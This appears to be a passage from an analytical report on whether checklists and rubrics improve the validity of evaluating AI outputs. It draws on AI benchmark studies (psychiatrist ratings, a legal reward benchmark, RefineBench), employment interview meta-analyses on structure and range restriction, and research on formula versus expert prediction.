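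Much of the disagreement was also systematic. On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. Interviews showed that the first gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the second was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues report a negative Krippendorff's alpha for this factor (−0.20) and take it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But the ICC was slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists put the replies in weakly similar orders but used different parts of the scale. Averaging the two sets of scores would give a 3 to a reply that one psychiatrist considers a 4 and the other a 2, and that score would reflect neither psychiatrist's standard.

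A more explicit item would probably remove this disagreement. Raters asked whether a reply states that it comes from an AI would almost always give the same answer. But they would agree because the item's writer had adopted the first psychiatrist's standard, and their agreement would not show whether that standard is better for users. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from education, where observers who define student engagement as raising a hand will agree very well but overlook engaged students who stay quiet. Thomas and colleagues also criticise researchers who let annotators discuss their disagreements until agreement passes some threshold, because the finished labels no longer show what the annotators disagreed about.

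Five headings helped AI judges agree, but detailed scales failed to do the same for psychiatrists. AI models that learned from much the same text may read a word like "style" in much the same way, whereas psychiatrists with different training and patients may read a word like "boundaries" differently. The replies in the second study may also have been more alike in quality, which would lower the ICC. Three psychiatrists are too few to settle this, and each rated every reply only once, so we can't tell how consistent their individual ratings would have been over time.

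The study also doesn't show that a checklist made agreement worse, because nobody gave overall verdicts for comparison. The psychiatrists seem to have formed overall impressions anyway. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, even though severe harm can be unlikely. A checklist with eight factors therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each one separately.

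### When the standard comes from the checklist

In the studies so far, the raters had no answer key. Other researchers do build one, but they use the checklist to build it, which causes criterion contamination. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, assembled 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions, with a label saying which answer in each pair is better. The pairs are for testing reward models. The researchers made them in four steps:

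1. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each question, working from a reference answer.
2. About 30 AI models answered the questions, and an automatic scorer marked the answers. For most tasks the scorer was a Gemini model applying the rubric. For a few, such as predicting a prison sentence, it was a fixed rule.
3. The researchers selected pairs with a clear gap between the two scores.
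4. A law student compared the two answers, with instructions to treat the rubric as the "primary basis" for the decision. The researchers kept the pair only if the student preferred the answer with the higher automatic score.

Suppose the higher-scoring answer contains a serious error that the rubric doesn't mention. If the student follows the rubric, the pair enters the benchmark with the worse answer marked as better. If the student spots the error and prefers the other answer, the researchers drop the pair instead of reversing the label. The benchmark therefore contains no pair in which an expert's objection overrules the rubric.

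Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the rubric favours the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs and the worse answer in the other 20. The student goes along with the rubric in 15 of those 20 and objects in the other 5, which are dropped, leaving a benchmark of 95 pairs. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly matches all 95 labels, while a judge that always recognises the better answer matches only 80, or 84%. If the labels had reflected actual quality in all 100 pairs, the first judge would have scored 80% and the second 100%, so the contaminated benchmark ranks the two judges in the wrong order.

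The attenuation formula can't correct for errors that the ratings and the standard share. Checklist B from the earlier example has a true validity of 0.35, but its validity would appear to be 0.75 if the standard were a second person using Checklist B. Contamination can also be less formal, as when a supervisor who knows an employee's interview score lets it influence a performance rating.

The amount of contamination in the legal benchmark is hard to estimate. The instructions let students depart from the rubric when two answers scored similarly on it and one had a serious professional error. But the researchers had already selected pairs with clearly different scores, so students would seldom have been able to do so. Students and the automatic scorer agreed about 80% of the time, which suggests that the researchers discarded roughly one pair in five. Some disagreements were presumably student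 mistakes, and others may have come from faults in the rubric or the scorer. Lawyers who hadn't seen the rubrics could have distinguished these causes, and the discarded pairs would have been the best place to look for errors that the rubrics missed.

Drafting tasks, such as writing an indictment, involve the longest documents, so the researchers also showed students the automatic scorer's reasoning. Students agreed with each other on 96% of the pairs checked twice and with the scorer on 90%. Both rates were the highest of the five categories, although one might expect people to disagree most about open-ended writing. The second check covered only about 5% of all pairs, and good and bad drafts may be easy to tell apart. But the reasoning students had just read may also have influenced their answers. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier work in which labels suggested by an AI made human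 annotators less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Huang and colleagues ran one test outside their benchmark. Ten reward models each picked the best of four answers to 100 questions, 50 each from the legal benchmarks LawBench and LexEval. The models that did well on Huang and colleagues' benchmark also picked better answers, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. This is useful evidence that the labels aren't arbitrary, but the test is less independent than it seems because about one in seven of the pairs in their benchmark also comes from LawBench. The ten models also differed greatly in general ability, and a strong model tends to beat a weak one on any sensible test. The result doesn't show whether the rubrics leave out something that matters.

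Another finding is ambiguous for the same reason. Giving a judge the reference answer helped it match the labels, raising Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to legal questions often having a definite answer. That is plausible, but the rubrics came from those same reference answers, so a judge that sees them should match the labels better even where the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. Asking judges to write their own rubrics first gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 1.3 points, while Kimi K2.5's fell by 8.8. A judge whose rubric stresses different things from the original will lose points on this benchmark, whether or not those things matter to a lawyer.

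### Asking experts about the items, or about the outputs

Researchers more commonly validate a checklist by asking experts to judge its items. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,000 difficult problems, each with about ten yes-or-no items. For most problems, AI models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers revised them. Experts with doctorates then reviewed all 854 items for a sample of 100 problems and judged 821 (96.1%) appropriate.

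This is useful evidence about the content of the items, because it would expose irrelevant or mistaken ones. Engineering did worst, with 10 of its 92 items failing. But the experts judged only the items they were given. If they had reviewed the four paracetamol items, they could have approved every one without anyone noticing that the dose was missing. To find gaps, the researchers would have needed to ask what else a good answer must contain, or to have experts rate answers without the checklist and look for cases where those ratings disagreed with the checklist results. The breakdown by subject also includes no items from law, which makes up 14% of the benchmark.

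Two other checks by Lee and colleagues have similar limits. They removed any item that the reference answer failed, but these made up only 1.1% of items, which is unsurprising because most items came from the reference answers. They also found that GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators 90% of the time on whether an answer met an item. Like the earlier audit of GPT-4o, this tests only how well the model applies the items.

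The benchmark's main results show how much a checklist score can rise once a model knows the items. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 18.7% of the problems at its first attempt. When it revised its answers without help, it reached 20.8% by the fifth attempt. When the researchers told it after each attempt which items it had missed, it reached 98.4%. The answers probably did improve, since most of the items are sensible, but the checklist doesn't measure whether they improved in ways its items don't cover.

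Si, Chu and colleagues (November 2026) came closer to an independent standard in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* They gave AI agents the background to a published AI paper and measured how closely the agents' ideas, experiment plans and write-ups matched those of the human authors. An AI model turned each human version into a checklist, people removed or rewrote the vague items, and a model then marked the agents' work against the edited checklist. To test the checklist scores, three researchers rated 20 of the outputs from 0 to 4 on how faithfully each matched the human version overall. The checklist scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.70 for ideas, 0.64 for experiment plans and 0.68 for write-ups. For AI judges that gave a single overall score, the highest correlations were 0.62, 0.59 and 0.64.

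Unlike the labels in the legal benchmark, these ratings could have contradicted the checklist. If it had left out something the raters cared about, the correlations would have been lower. Still, the test was not fully independent. The same three researchers had helped to verify the checklists, so they may have had the items in mind when they rated. More seriously, Si and colleagues chose the weights for the checklist's dimensions by searching for the combination that correlated best with human judgments, after equal weights had done relatively poorly. They mention no separate set of examples for testing the result. Weights tuned on a small sample will partly fit chance patterns in that sample, an advantage the AI judges did not have.

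The sample is also too small to show that the checklist did better. With 20 examples, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.87, which easily includes the AI judges' results. Noise in the human ratings matters less. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.72, which limits even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.85 with them.

Both the checklist and the raters measured resemblance to the human paper, so an agent with a better idea than the paper's authors would score badly with both. That is fine for a study of whether agents reproduce human decisions, but using the same scores to measure research quality would be a case of criterion deficiency.

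### When conformity is the goal

One good defence of shared criteria is that some questions have a right answer because an authority has set it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators are encouraged to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a single view set out in the guidelines. In an experiment on hate speech, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more than those who gave their personal opinions, though neither group was doing the job badly. Disagreement in prescriptive work means that a guideline is unclear or that someone has misapplied it, whereas in descriptive work it shows how people's views differ, which is what the labels are meant to capture.

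Parts of the legal benchmark are clearly prescriptive. One question is about the content of Article 22 of China's Family Education Promotion Law, and its rubric is the text of the article. A student who uses that rubric is marking answers against the law itself, so the contamination objection doesn't apply. Another question is about what an agency should do when a company fails to pay a fine. The rubric requires the answer to say that the agency adds 3% a day, up to the amount of the original fine. An answer that mentions only "a specified proportion" is less complete, whatever a lawyer thinks of its style. This argument is much weaker for tasks like drafting a defence pleading, where two lawyers could follow every rule and still produce documents of very different quality.

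A company can also set a policy on a question that experts can't settle. For example, a company running a mental health chatbot could require every reply to state that it comes from an AI. Raters checking compliance would then be right to apply the first psychiatrist's standard and ignore the second's, and high agreement among them would be a fair sign that they understood the rule. The psychiatrists' disagreement would still matter when the company chose its policy.

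Even then, the standard is the policy, not the checklist. Someone who turns a long policy into ten items can leave out an exception or make a vague rule sound precise, and raters who use those items will repeat the mistake. A better check is to have people who know the full policy judge a sample of outputs without seeing the checklist.

A reply can follow a policy and still be unsafe. For example, a rater who checked only Sparrow's specific rules would have passed the harmful conversations that none of those rules covered. In mental health, the outcome that matters may be whether someone seeks help or stays in treatment, which can take months to become clear. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that there is "no blood test for a good response". A company can measure compliance with its policy from the replies alone, but to find out whether the policy protects people, it would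 have to learn what happened to them afterwards.

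## Structured job interviews: does the gain exceed what reliability predicts?

Employers can often compare an interviewer's scores with supervisors' later ratings of the applicants who were hired. Psychologists have calculated this correlation many times, for both scripted and free-flowing interviews. We can check their results against the benchmark from the attenuation formula. If structure only makes interviewers more consistent, validity should rise by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of the new reliability to the old, and no further.

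### What structuring an interview changes

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer might ask one applicant about a previous job and another about their ambitions, then record an overall impression. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions, such as how they once dealt with an angry client, and scores each answer separately. Interviewers often score answers on an anchored scale, which describes what makes an answer poor, acceptable or excellent.

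Structuring an interview can involve many different changes. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) uses a list of 15 that Michael Campion, a co-author, helped draw up in 1997. Seven concern the interview's content, such as basing questions on an analysis of the job, asking everyone the same questions and limiting follow-ups. The other eight concern evaluation, such as rating each answer, using anchored scales and taking notes. Across 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010, the average was about six of the 15. Roughly three quarters used the same questions for everyone and two thirds used anchored scales, but only 11% combined the scores by formula.

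Two studies of "structured interviews" may therefore have tested quite different things. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, call this variation a largely unexplored source of differences in validity.

Changes to content also affect what interviewers learn about an applicant. Huffcutt, Roth and colleagues (2001), in *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews*, sorted 338 ratings from 47 studies by the quality each was meant to measure, such as social skill or job knowledge. Highly structured interviews tended to focus on different qualities from loosely structured ones. They concluded that structured interviews are more valid partly because they concentrate on qualities more closely related to job performance. If so, some of the gain comes from asking about more relevant qualities, and scoring the old questions more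 consistently would not have produced it.

### Checking interviews against later performance

McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. Even interviewers in the unstructured interviews had to give a rating, because the correlations couldn't be calculated without one. McDaniel and colleagues therefore suspect that the casual interviews common in business are less valid than the ones they pooled. But for a comparison with AI feedback, a recorded overall rating is the right baseline.

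| Outcome | Interview | Correlations pooled | Observed validity | Corrected for noise in the outcome | Also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Structured | 106 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Job performance | Unstructured | 39 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Training performance | Structured | 26 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Training performance | Unstructured | 30 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

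The first correction allows for random error in the outcome, job performance. McDaniel and colleagues assumed that measures of job performance had a reliability of 0.60, so they divided the observed correlations by √0.60. They did not correct for random error in the interviewers' ratings, because employers have to use interviews as they are.

The second correction is for range restriction. A firm sees how well people work only if it hired them, and most of the people it hired interviewed well. Suppose applicants score from 1 to 10 and the firm hires everyone above 7. The difference between an 8 and a 9 may predict little about how well two people will work, even if the difference between a 2 and a 9 would predict a lot. The correlation among hires is therefore lower than it would be among all applicants. In the 14 estimates that McDaniel and colleagues used, the standard deviation of interview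 scores among hires averaged 68% of that among applicants, and they used this figure to correct all their results.

Structured interviews predict job performance clearly better than unstructured ones, with a validity of 0.44 against 0.33. They predict training performance slightly less well, at 0.34 against 0.36. Almost 80% of the people in the unstructured training group came from one 1947 study, so the 0.36 is less general than the number of people suggests. But that study's observed validity of 0.22 was close to the group's observed average, so it didn't skew the result.

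In another meta-analysis from 1994, Huffcutt and Arthur graded interviews by how much discretion interviewers had over questions and scoring. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) report in *The Employment Interview* that the meta-analysis's estimate for highly structured interviews was 0.57. They find this figure hard to interpret because it includes a correction for range restriction, which can change estimates dramatically.

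### What reliability alone would predict

Calculating the benchmark also requires the reliability of each kind of interview. Conway, Jako and Goodman pooled 111 studies in 1995, and Judge and colleagues report their average reliabilities for one-to-one interviews as 0.37 for unstructured interviews and 0.59 for highly structured ones. If structure had only removed random error, validity should have risen from 0.33 to 0.33 × √(0.59 ÷ 0.37), or about 0.42. The actual figure is 0.44. On this calculation, reliability accounts for about four fifths of the gain, and structured interviews resemble Checklist A, which only made raters more consistent.

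However, that calculation combines validities estimated for applicants (0.33 and 0.44) with reliabilities that Oh and colleagues treat as coming from people already hired. Reliability is higher among applicants because they differ more from one another, while the random error in their scores is the same size.

If the standard deviation among hires is 68% of that among applicants, the variance is 46%. In unstructured interviews with a reliability of 0.37 among hires, random error makes up 63% of the variance among hires. That is 0.63 × 0.46, or 29%, of the variance among applicants, which leaves a reliability of 0.71 among applicants. For structured interviews, a reliability of 0.59 among hires would give 0.81 among applicants. Oh and colleagues arrive at 0.84, apparently because they used a figure for the second-highest of Conway's five levels of structure.

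With reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.84, the predicted validity is only 0.36. With these values, reliability explains about a quarter of the gain in validity, so structured interviews look more like Checklist C, which also brought ratings closer to what they were meant to measure.

The second calculation is consistent, since its validities and reliabilities both refer to applicants, but we can also do a consistent calculation for hires by leaving out the correction for range restriction. The prediction is then 0.23 × √(0.59 ÷ 0.37), or 0.29, against an actual figure of 0.31, so reliability again explains most of the gain. The two calculations disagree because they rest on different assumptions about how firms choose people. McDaniel and colleagues' correction assumes that firms hired on the interview scores themselves, random error included. The conversion of the reliabilities assumes that hiring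 left the random error untouched, which would be true only if firms had hired on something else.

Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, tested whether higher reliability fully explains why structured interviews predict job performance better. They took four data sets from earlier meta-analyses and statistically removed the random error from the interview scores. If reliability were the only advantage of structure, structured and unstructured interviews should then have predicted performance equally well, and in the first data set they did. In the second, structured interviews still had the higher true-score correlation with performance ratings, so structure had done more than reduce random error. In the other two, unstructured interviews had the higher correlation, as one would expect if structure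 had left out something useful. Schmidt and Zimmerman called the support for their hypothesis mixed.

Their study also estimated that the average of three or four unstructured interviews is as valid as one structured interview. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer if one unstructured interview has a reliability of 0.37. Averaging three then raises validity from 0.33 to 0.43, and averaging four to 0.45. But if the reliability is 0.71, no number of unstructured interviews is enough, because removing all their random error would raise validity only to 0.33 ÷ √0.71, or 0.39. Whether an employer can replace structure with more interviewers therefore depends on the same unsettled assumption about reliability.

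### The dispute over range restriction

Oh and colleagues reanalyzed McDaniel's data with a correction for indirect range restriction. Firms rarely hire on interview scores alone; they also look at CVs, tests and references, and some applicants turn down offers. This indirect selection makes hires more alike in the qualities that an interview measures, but it doesn't reduce the random error in their interview scores.

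This matters most for noisy interviews. If the total spread of scores shrinks to 68% of its original size while random error stays the same, the spread of true scores must have shrunk further. Oh and colleagues estimate that it shrank to 60% for structured interviews and 49% for unstructured ones, so the unstructured interviews get the larger correction. Before any correction, the validities they found for job performance were 0.27 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. After correction, both were 0.56.

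A second adjustment put unstructured interviews ahead. Researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes a method look better than it is. To adjust for this, Oh and colleagues used trim and fill, a technique that adds hypothetical studies to lopsided published results to make them symmetrical. It added 19 to the 106 results for structured interviews and none to the 39 for unstructured ones. The estimate for structured interviews fell to 0.45 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.54), while the estimate for unstructured interviews stayed at 0.56 (0.45 to 0.64). For training performance, the final figures were 0.39 for structured interviews and 0.53 for unstructured ones. Nobody can check whether the 19 missing studies exist, and Oh and colleagues present the adjusted figures as a test of how sensitive the results are.

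They suggest that free-flowing interviews might do so well because a skilled interviewer can move on once an applicant has shown competence and spend the time on doubtful areas. An informal conversation may also make applicants less guarded. If so, a fixed script would lose holistic signal, because it would keep the interviewer from learning something valid.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated the validity of structured interviews at 0.42, the highest of any selection method they examined. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), they estimated 0.19 for unstructured interviews. In a widely cited 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter had put structured interviews at 0.51 and unstructured ones at 0.38.

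Sackett and colleagues object mainly to the source of the correction factors. In a predictive study, researchers score applicants and later measure the performance of those hired, so they can see how much hiring narrowed the range of scores. In a concurrent study, they interview current employees, whom the firm chose by some other method. The range usually narrows much less in concurrent studies, which make up about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues reviewed. Earlier researchers nonetheless applied the large correction from predictive studies to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues propose making no correction unless there is a sound basis for estimating its size.

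This is a serious problem for Oh and colleagues' result, because the size of their correction brought unstructured interviews level with structured ones. They report that, on average, 73% of the correlations they analysed came from concurrent studies or from studies in which interviewers could see applicants' other test scores, and they took this as evidence that the restriction was indirect. But if much of that 73% is concurrent, then by Sackett and colleagues' argument many of those correlations needed little correction.

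Critics replied that concurrent studies can be heavily restricted too. Ones and Viswesvaran pointed out that ability tests show similar observed validities in concurrent and predictive studies. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer that this comparison mixes studies in which employers used the test for hiring with studies in which they did not. They cite an earlier meta-analysis that separated the two, in which ability tests had a validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the test played no part in hiring, and 0.26 where it did.

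They accept that restriction can be large in a concurrent study, but only if the original hiring method correlated at about 0.70 or more with the new one and the firm hired a small fraction of applicants, which they consider uncommon. Interviews could be an exception when a firm originally hired by interview. Oh and colleagues put the reliability of unstructured interviews at 0.71, which is their estimate of the correlation between two separate interviews among applicants, and this just meets the threshold. Even then, for restriction to be large, the firm would have had to rely almost entirely on the first interview and reject most applicants.

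The choice of studies also matters. *Moving Forward Indirectly* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2014) corrected for indirect range restriction, as Oh and colleagues did, but used a different set of studies, with 92 correlations from 7,389 people. Its validity estimates for four levels of structure, from lowest to highest, were 0.20, 0.46, 0.71 and 0.70, so validity rose steeply and then levelled off.

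The table below applies the reliability benchmark to all these estimates, using both pairs of reliabilities.

| Estimates | Unstructured | Predicted for structured (0.37 and 0.59) | Predicted for structured (0.71 and 0.84) | Actual for structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, job performance | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| McDaniel and colleagues, training | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
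| Oh and colleagues, job performance | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| The same, adjusted for missing studies | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues (2014), lowest and highest structure | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Sackett and colleagues, job performance | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Structured interviews beat the prediction in three rows and fall short of it in the other three, whichever pair of reliabilities is used. In the last two rows, the gains are far too large for reliability to explain. If an unstructured interview has a validity of 0.19 and a reliability of 0.37, removing all its random error would raise its validity only to 0.31.

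For job performance, the evidence that structure improves more than reliability is stronger than the evidence against it. Both unfavourable results depend on applying a large correction to many studies that may not need it, and one also depends on hypothetical studies. But the size of the extra gain is very uncertain. Without correction for range restriction, McDaniel's figures were 0.31 for structured interviews and 0.23 for unstructured ones, a much smaller gap than 0.42 versus 0.19. Some of the difference between these gaps must come from which studies each team included or how they classified them. Structured and unstructured interviews were also mostly examined in separate studies, so differences between jobs and employers could account for part of the gap.

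The validity of structured interviews also varies widely around the average of 0.42. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, so a firm that adopts a structured interview can't assume that its own will reach the average.

### Supervisors' ratings as a standard

Most of these figures use supervisors' ratings as the measure of good work. Two supervisors who rate the same employee don't agree especially well. McDaniel and colleagues cite a study of 9,975 employees in which the correlation between two supervisors' ratings was 0.48. Random disagreement lowers the validity of both types of interview in the same proportion, so it can't explain why one does better. Criterion contamination and criterion deficiency are harder to rule out because they could favour one type.

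Likability is a plausible source of contamination because, as Hough and Oswald note in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, it can affect both the interview score and the later performance rating, which raises the correlation between them. Suppose a charming accountant makes careless mistakes. If the interviewer and the supervisor both give high marks because they like the accountant, the interview will appear to have predicted good work. Huffcutt and Murphy say that anchored scales don't fully prevent this, and that confident speakers can still impress structured interviewers. Judge and colleagues also describe studies in which interviewers favoured applicants of their own race, even in structured interviews. If supervisors share such a bias, the interview will seem more valid than it is.

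It also matters whether supervisors rate employees for the firm's own records or only for a study. McDaniel and colleagues consider the research ratings more accurate, because in official appraisals supervisors tend to be more lenient and to let one general impression of an employee affect every rating. The estimates for interviews about job-related matters were as follows:

| Kind of performance rating | Structured | Unstructured |
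|---|---|---|
| For research only | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| For the firm's records | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Structured interviews predict supervisors' ratings better than unstructured ones only when the ratings are made for research. If research ratings are more accurate than official appraisals, this result favors structure. Unstructured interviews and official appraisals may both favor people who are easy to get along with, which would explain why structured interviews have no lead on the appraisals. But the unstructured figure for research ratings comes from only nine correlations and 531 people, so the pattern could be due to chance.

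Supervisor ratings can also leave out part of job performance, which may include helping colleagues and avoiding misconduct as well as doing assigned tasks. Sackett and colleagues say that studies often don't report which of these the supervisors rated. In their reply to critics, they acknowledge that supervisor ratings may be deficient and that they still dominate the evidence on hiring methods.

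Deficiency can make a structured interview look more valid than it is if the interview and the performance rating leave out the same things. Hough and Oswald argue that structured interviews work well largely because they measure the same qualities as the performance rating, especially when both are based on an analysis of the job. Basing both on that analysis is sensible if it is complete. If it overlooks honesty, for example, the interviewer won't ask about it and the supervisor won't rate it, so the interview will seem valid even if it lets dishonest people through. If an unstructured interviewer noticed that a candidate was dishonest, that wouldn't raise the interview's measured validity, because the rating leaves honesty out.

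Training results depend less on whether a supervisor likes someone. When a study offered several measures of training performance, McDaniel and colleagues used a test of job knowledge rather than an instructor's rating. Structured interviews showed no advantage in predicting training results, so part of their advantage elsewhere may come from faults in supervisor ratings. It could equally be that success in training depends on general mental ability, which unstructured interviews may reveal well. The evidence for the second explanation is inconsistent. In one meta-analysis cited by Oh and colleagues, the correlation between interview scores and ability fell from 0.52 to 0.40 to 0.35 as structure increased. In another, it rose from 0.29 to 0.48 and then fell to 0.22.

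Job performance can be measured more directly than by a supervisor's general impression. Sackett and colleagues describe US Army research from the 1980s in which soldiers carried out set tasks, such as repairing a radio, while trained observers recorded whether they performed each step correctly. But soldiers probably try harder while someone is watching, so the results may be a poor guide to how they work on an ordinary day.

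### Gathering evidence and scoring it

Interviewers help create the evidence they judge. Two people who interview the same applicant separately may hear different things, whereas two people who rate the same chatbot reply read the same words. We can see how much this matters by comparing agreement between people who sat in on the same interview with agreement between people who held separate ones.

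McDaniel and colleagues report average reliabilities of 0.81 for raters of the same interview and 0.52 for separate interviews. They conclude that about 19% of the variance in interview scores comes from raters disagreeing over the same answers, and about 29% comes from applicants answering differently from one interview to the next. Some of that 29% may come from interviewers asking different questions or following up on different points. Standard questions can reduce this part of the error, but a checklist for rating a finished text cannot, because every rater already has the same evidence.

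The possible gain from more reliable scoring is therefore smaller for finished texts. Among people who rated the same interview, average reliability was 0.68 for unstructured interviews about job-related matters and 0.84 for structured ones. Reliability alone would multiply validity by √(0.84 ÷ 0.68), or 1.11. For separate interviews, with reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.59, the multiplier is 1.26. Even the smaller figure may include some benefit from better questions, since clear questions tend to produce answers that are easier to score. The gain for AI ratings depends on how much raters disagree to begin with, so these figures can't be used to predict it. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a checklist to provide the whole benefit of a structured interview.

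AI developers often already give every model the same prompts, just as interviewers ask every applicant the same questions in a structured interview. Choosing better prompts could improve the evidence further, as job-related questions do in interviews, but that would change the test itself and help people giving overall verdicts as well as people using a checklist.

Some of the problems that structure solves in interviews are also milder with text. Judge and colleagues describe an experiment in which managers watched a 20-minute recorded interview and then answered 20 factual questions about it. On average, they got only half right. Notes and immediate scoring help someone who can't replay the conversation. A rater can reread a short chatbot reply, although someone judging hours of work by an AI agent may have much the same difficulty as the managers.

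Adversarial probing is the closest parallel to a job interview, because the rater also decides what to ask. Like a set of interview questions, Sparrow's specific rules changed what testers looked for and found. But a fixed list can stop a tester from following up an odd reply. Oh and colleagues think the freedom to follow up may help unstructured interviewers.

A checklist for a finished text can also add evidence if raters have to look something up to complete it. The five-item paracetamol checklist similarly added evidence by printing the recommended dose range beside the item. A fair test of the checklist format would give the same dose range to people making overall judgments. Otherwise, a gain in validity might come entirely from the extra information, and the developer could have achieved the same gain without splitting the judgment into parts.

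## Formulas against expert judgment: who should combine the items?

Once raters have scored the items on a checklist, a formula can add up the scores to produce a verdict, or the rater can look them over and decide. In most structured interviews, the interviewer decides. Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have compared the two approaches by having experts and formulas predict the same outcome, such as a diagnosis or a student's grades.

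### Collecting information and combining it

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl separated collecting information from combining it into a prediction, two jobs that experts usually do together. A psychiatrist who notes how anxious a patient seems is collecting information by judgment, while a questionnaire collects it mechanically. Either kind of information can go into a formula or into an expert's overall opinion, and Meehl asked which way of combining it works better. Some of the formulas he reviewed used psychiatrists' rather impressionistic ratings as inputs, so a formula can still depend on human judgment.

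A checklist scored by formula changes both what raters look for and how their answers are combined. The research on formulas mostly concerns how answers are combined, and it can't show whether the checklist has the right items.

Meehl found about 20 comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5% in a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Neither method had a clear lead in many of the 136 studies, but a formula is usually cheaper.

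The most useful comparison for checklists comes from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies, choosing comparisons in which the expert had at least the same information as the formula. The figures below are correlations with the outcome, not corrected for range restriction or random error.

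| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Training performance | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Researchers had chosen the weights in many of these formulas to fit the outcome, an advantage that AI rubrics lack. Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns, so Kuncel and colleagues adjusted for them. Under their strictest adjustment, the formulas no longer outperformed the experts on two of the outcomes, though the experts did not outperform the formulas either.

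However, a formula can predict better than experts even without fitted weights, so fitting doesn't explain the whole result. In eight of the 25 samples, the formula just added or averaged the scores with equal weights, and it predicted better than the experts in all eight, by between 0.07 and 0.17. Some of those samples come from the same study, so they are not eight independent confirmations.

Experts did better than the formula in only one sample, a 1964 study of 38 students. The correlation with later academic achievement was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. That sample accounts for the near tie in the table's last row. Without it, the experts' average falls from 0.46 to about 0.38. The faculty may have known something about the students that their test scores and grades didn't show, but 38 students are too few to support a strong conclusion.

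### Replacing judges with their own formulas

A formula can improve on an expert even when nobody knows the outcome. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed this with 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. This "model of the judge" used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses.

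The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models built from those ratings averaged 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, since 86% of the models did better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% still did better. Unlike people, a weighted sum isn't affected by tiredness or distraction.

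Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which gave a correlation of 0.35. Modelling that average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to correct, and it lost some valid judgment that a weighted sum couldn't express. A developer who can afford several raters per output may therefore gain more from averaging their overall verdicts than from modelling them. Modelling costs less because the experts don't have to judge every case, but neither method removes errors that the experts share.

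In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested whether the models work because they capture the experts' knowledge of how much each score matters. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated 10,000 formulas for each of five studies, giving the scores weights of random size but with the correct sign, so that a good score always counted in a person's favour. They also tried equal weights.

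| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
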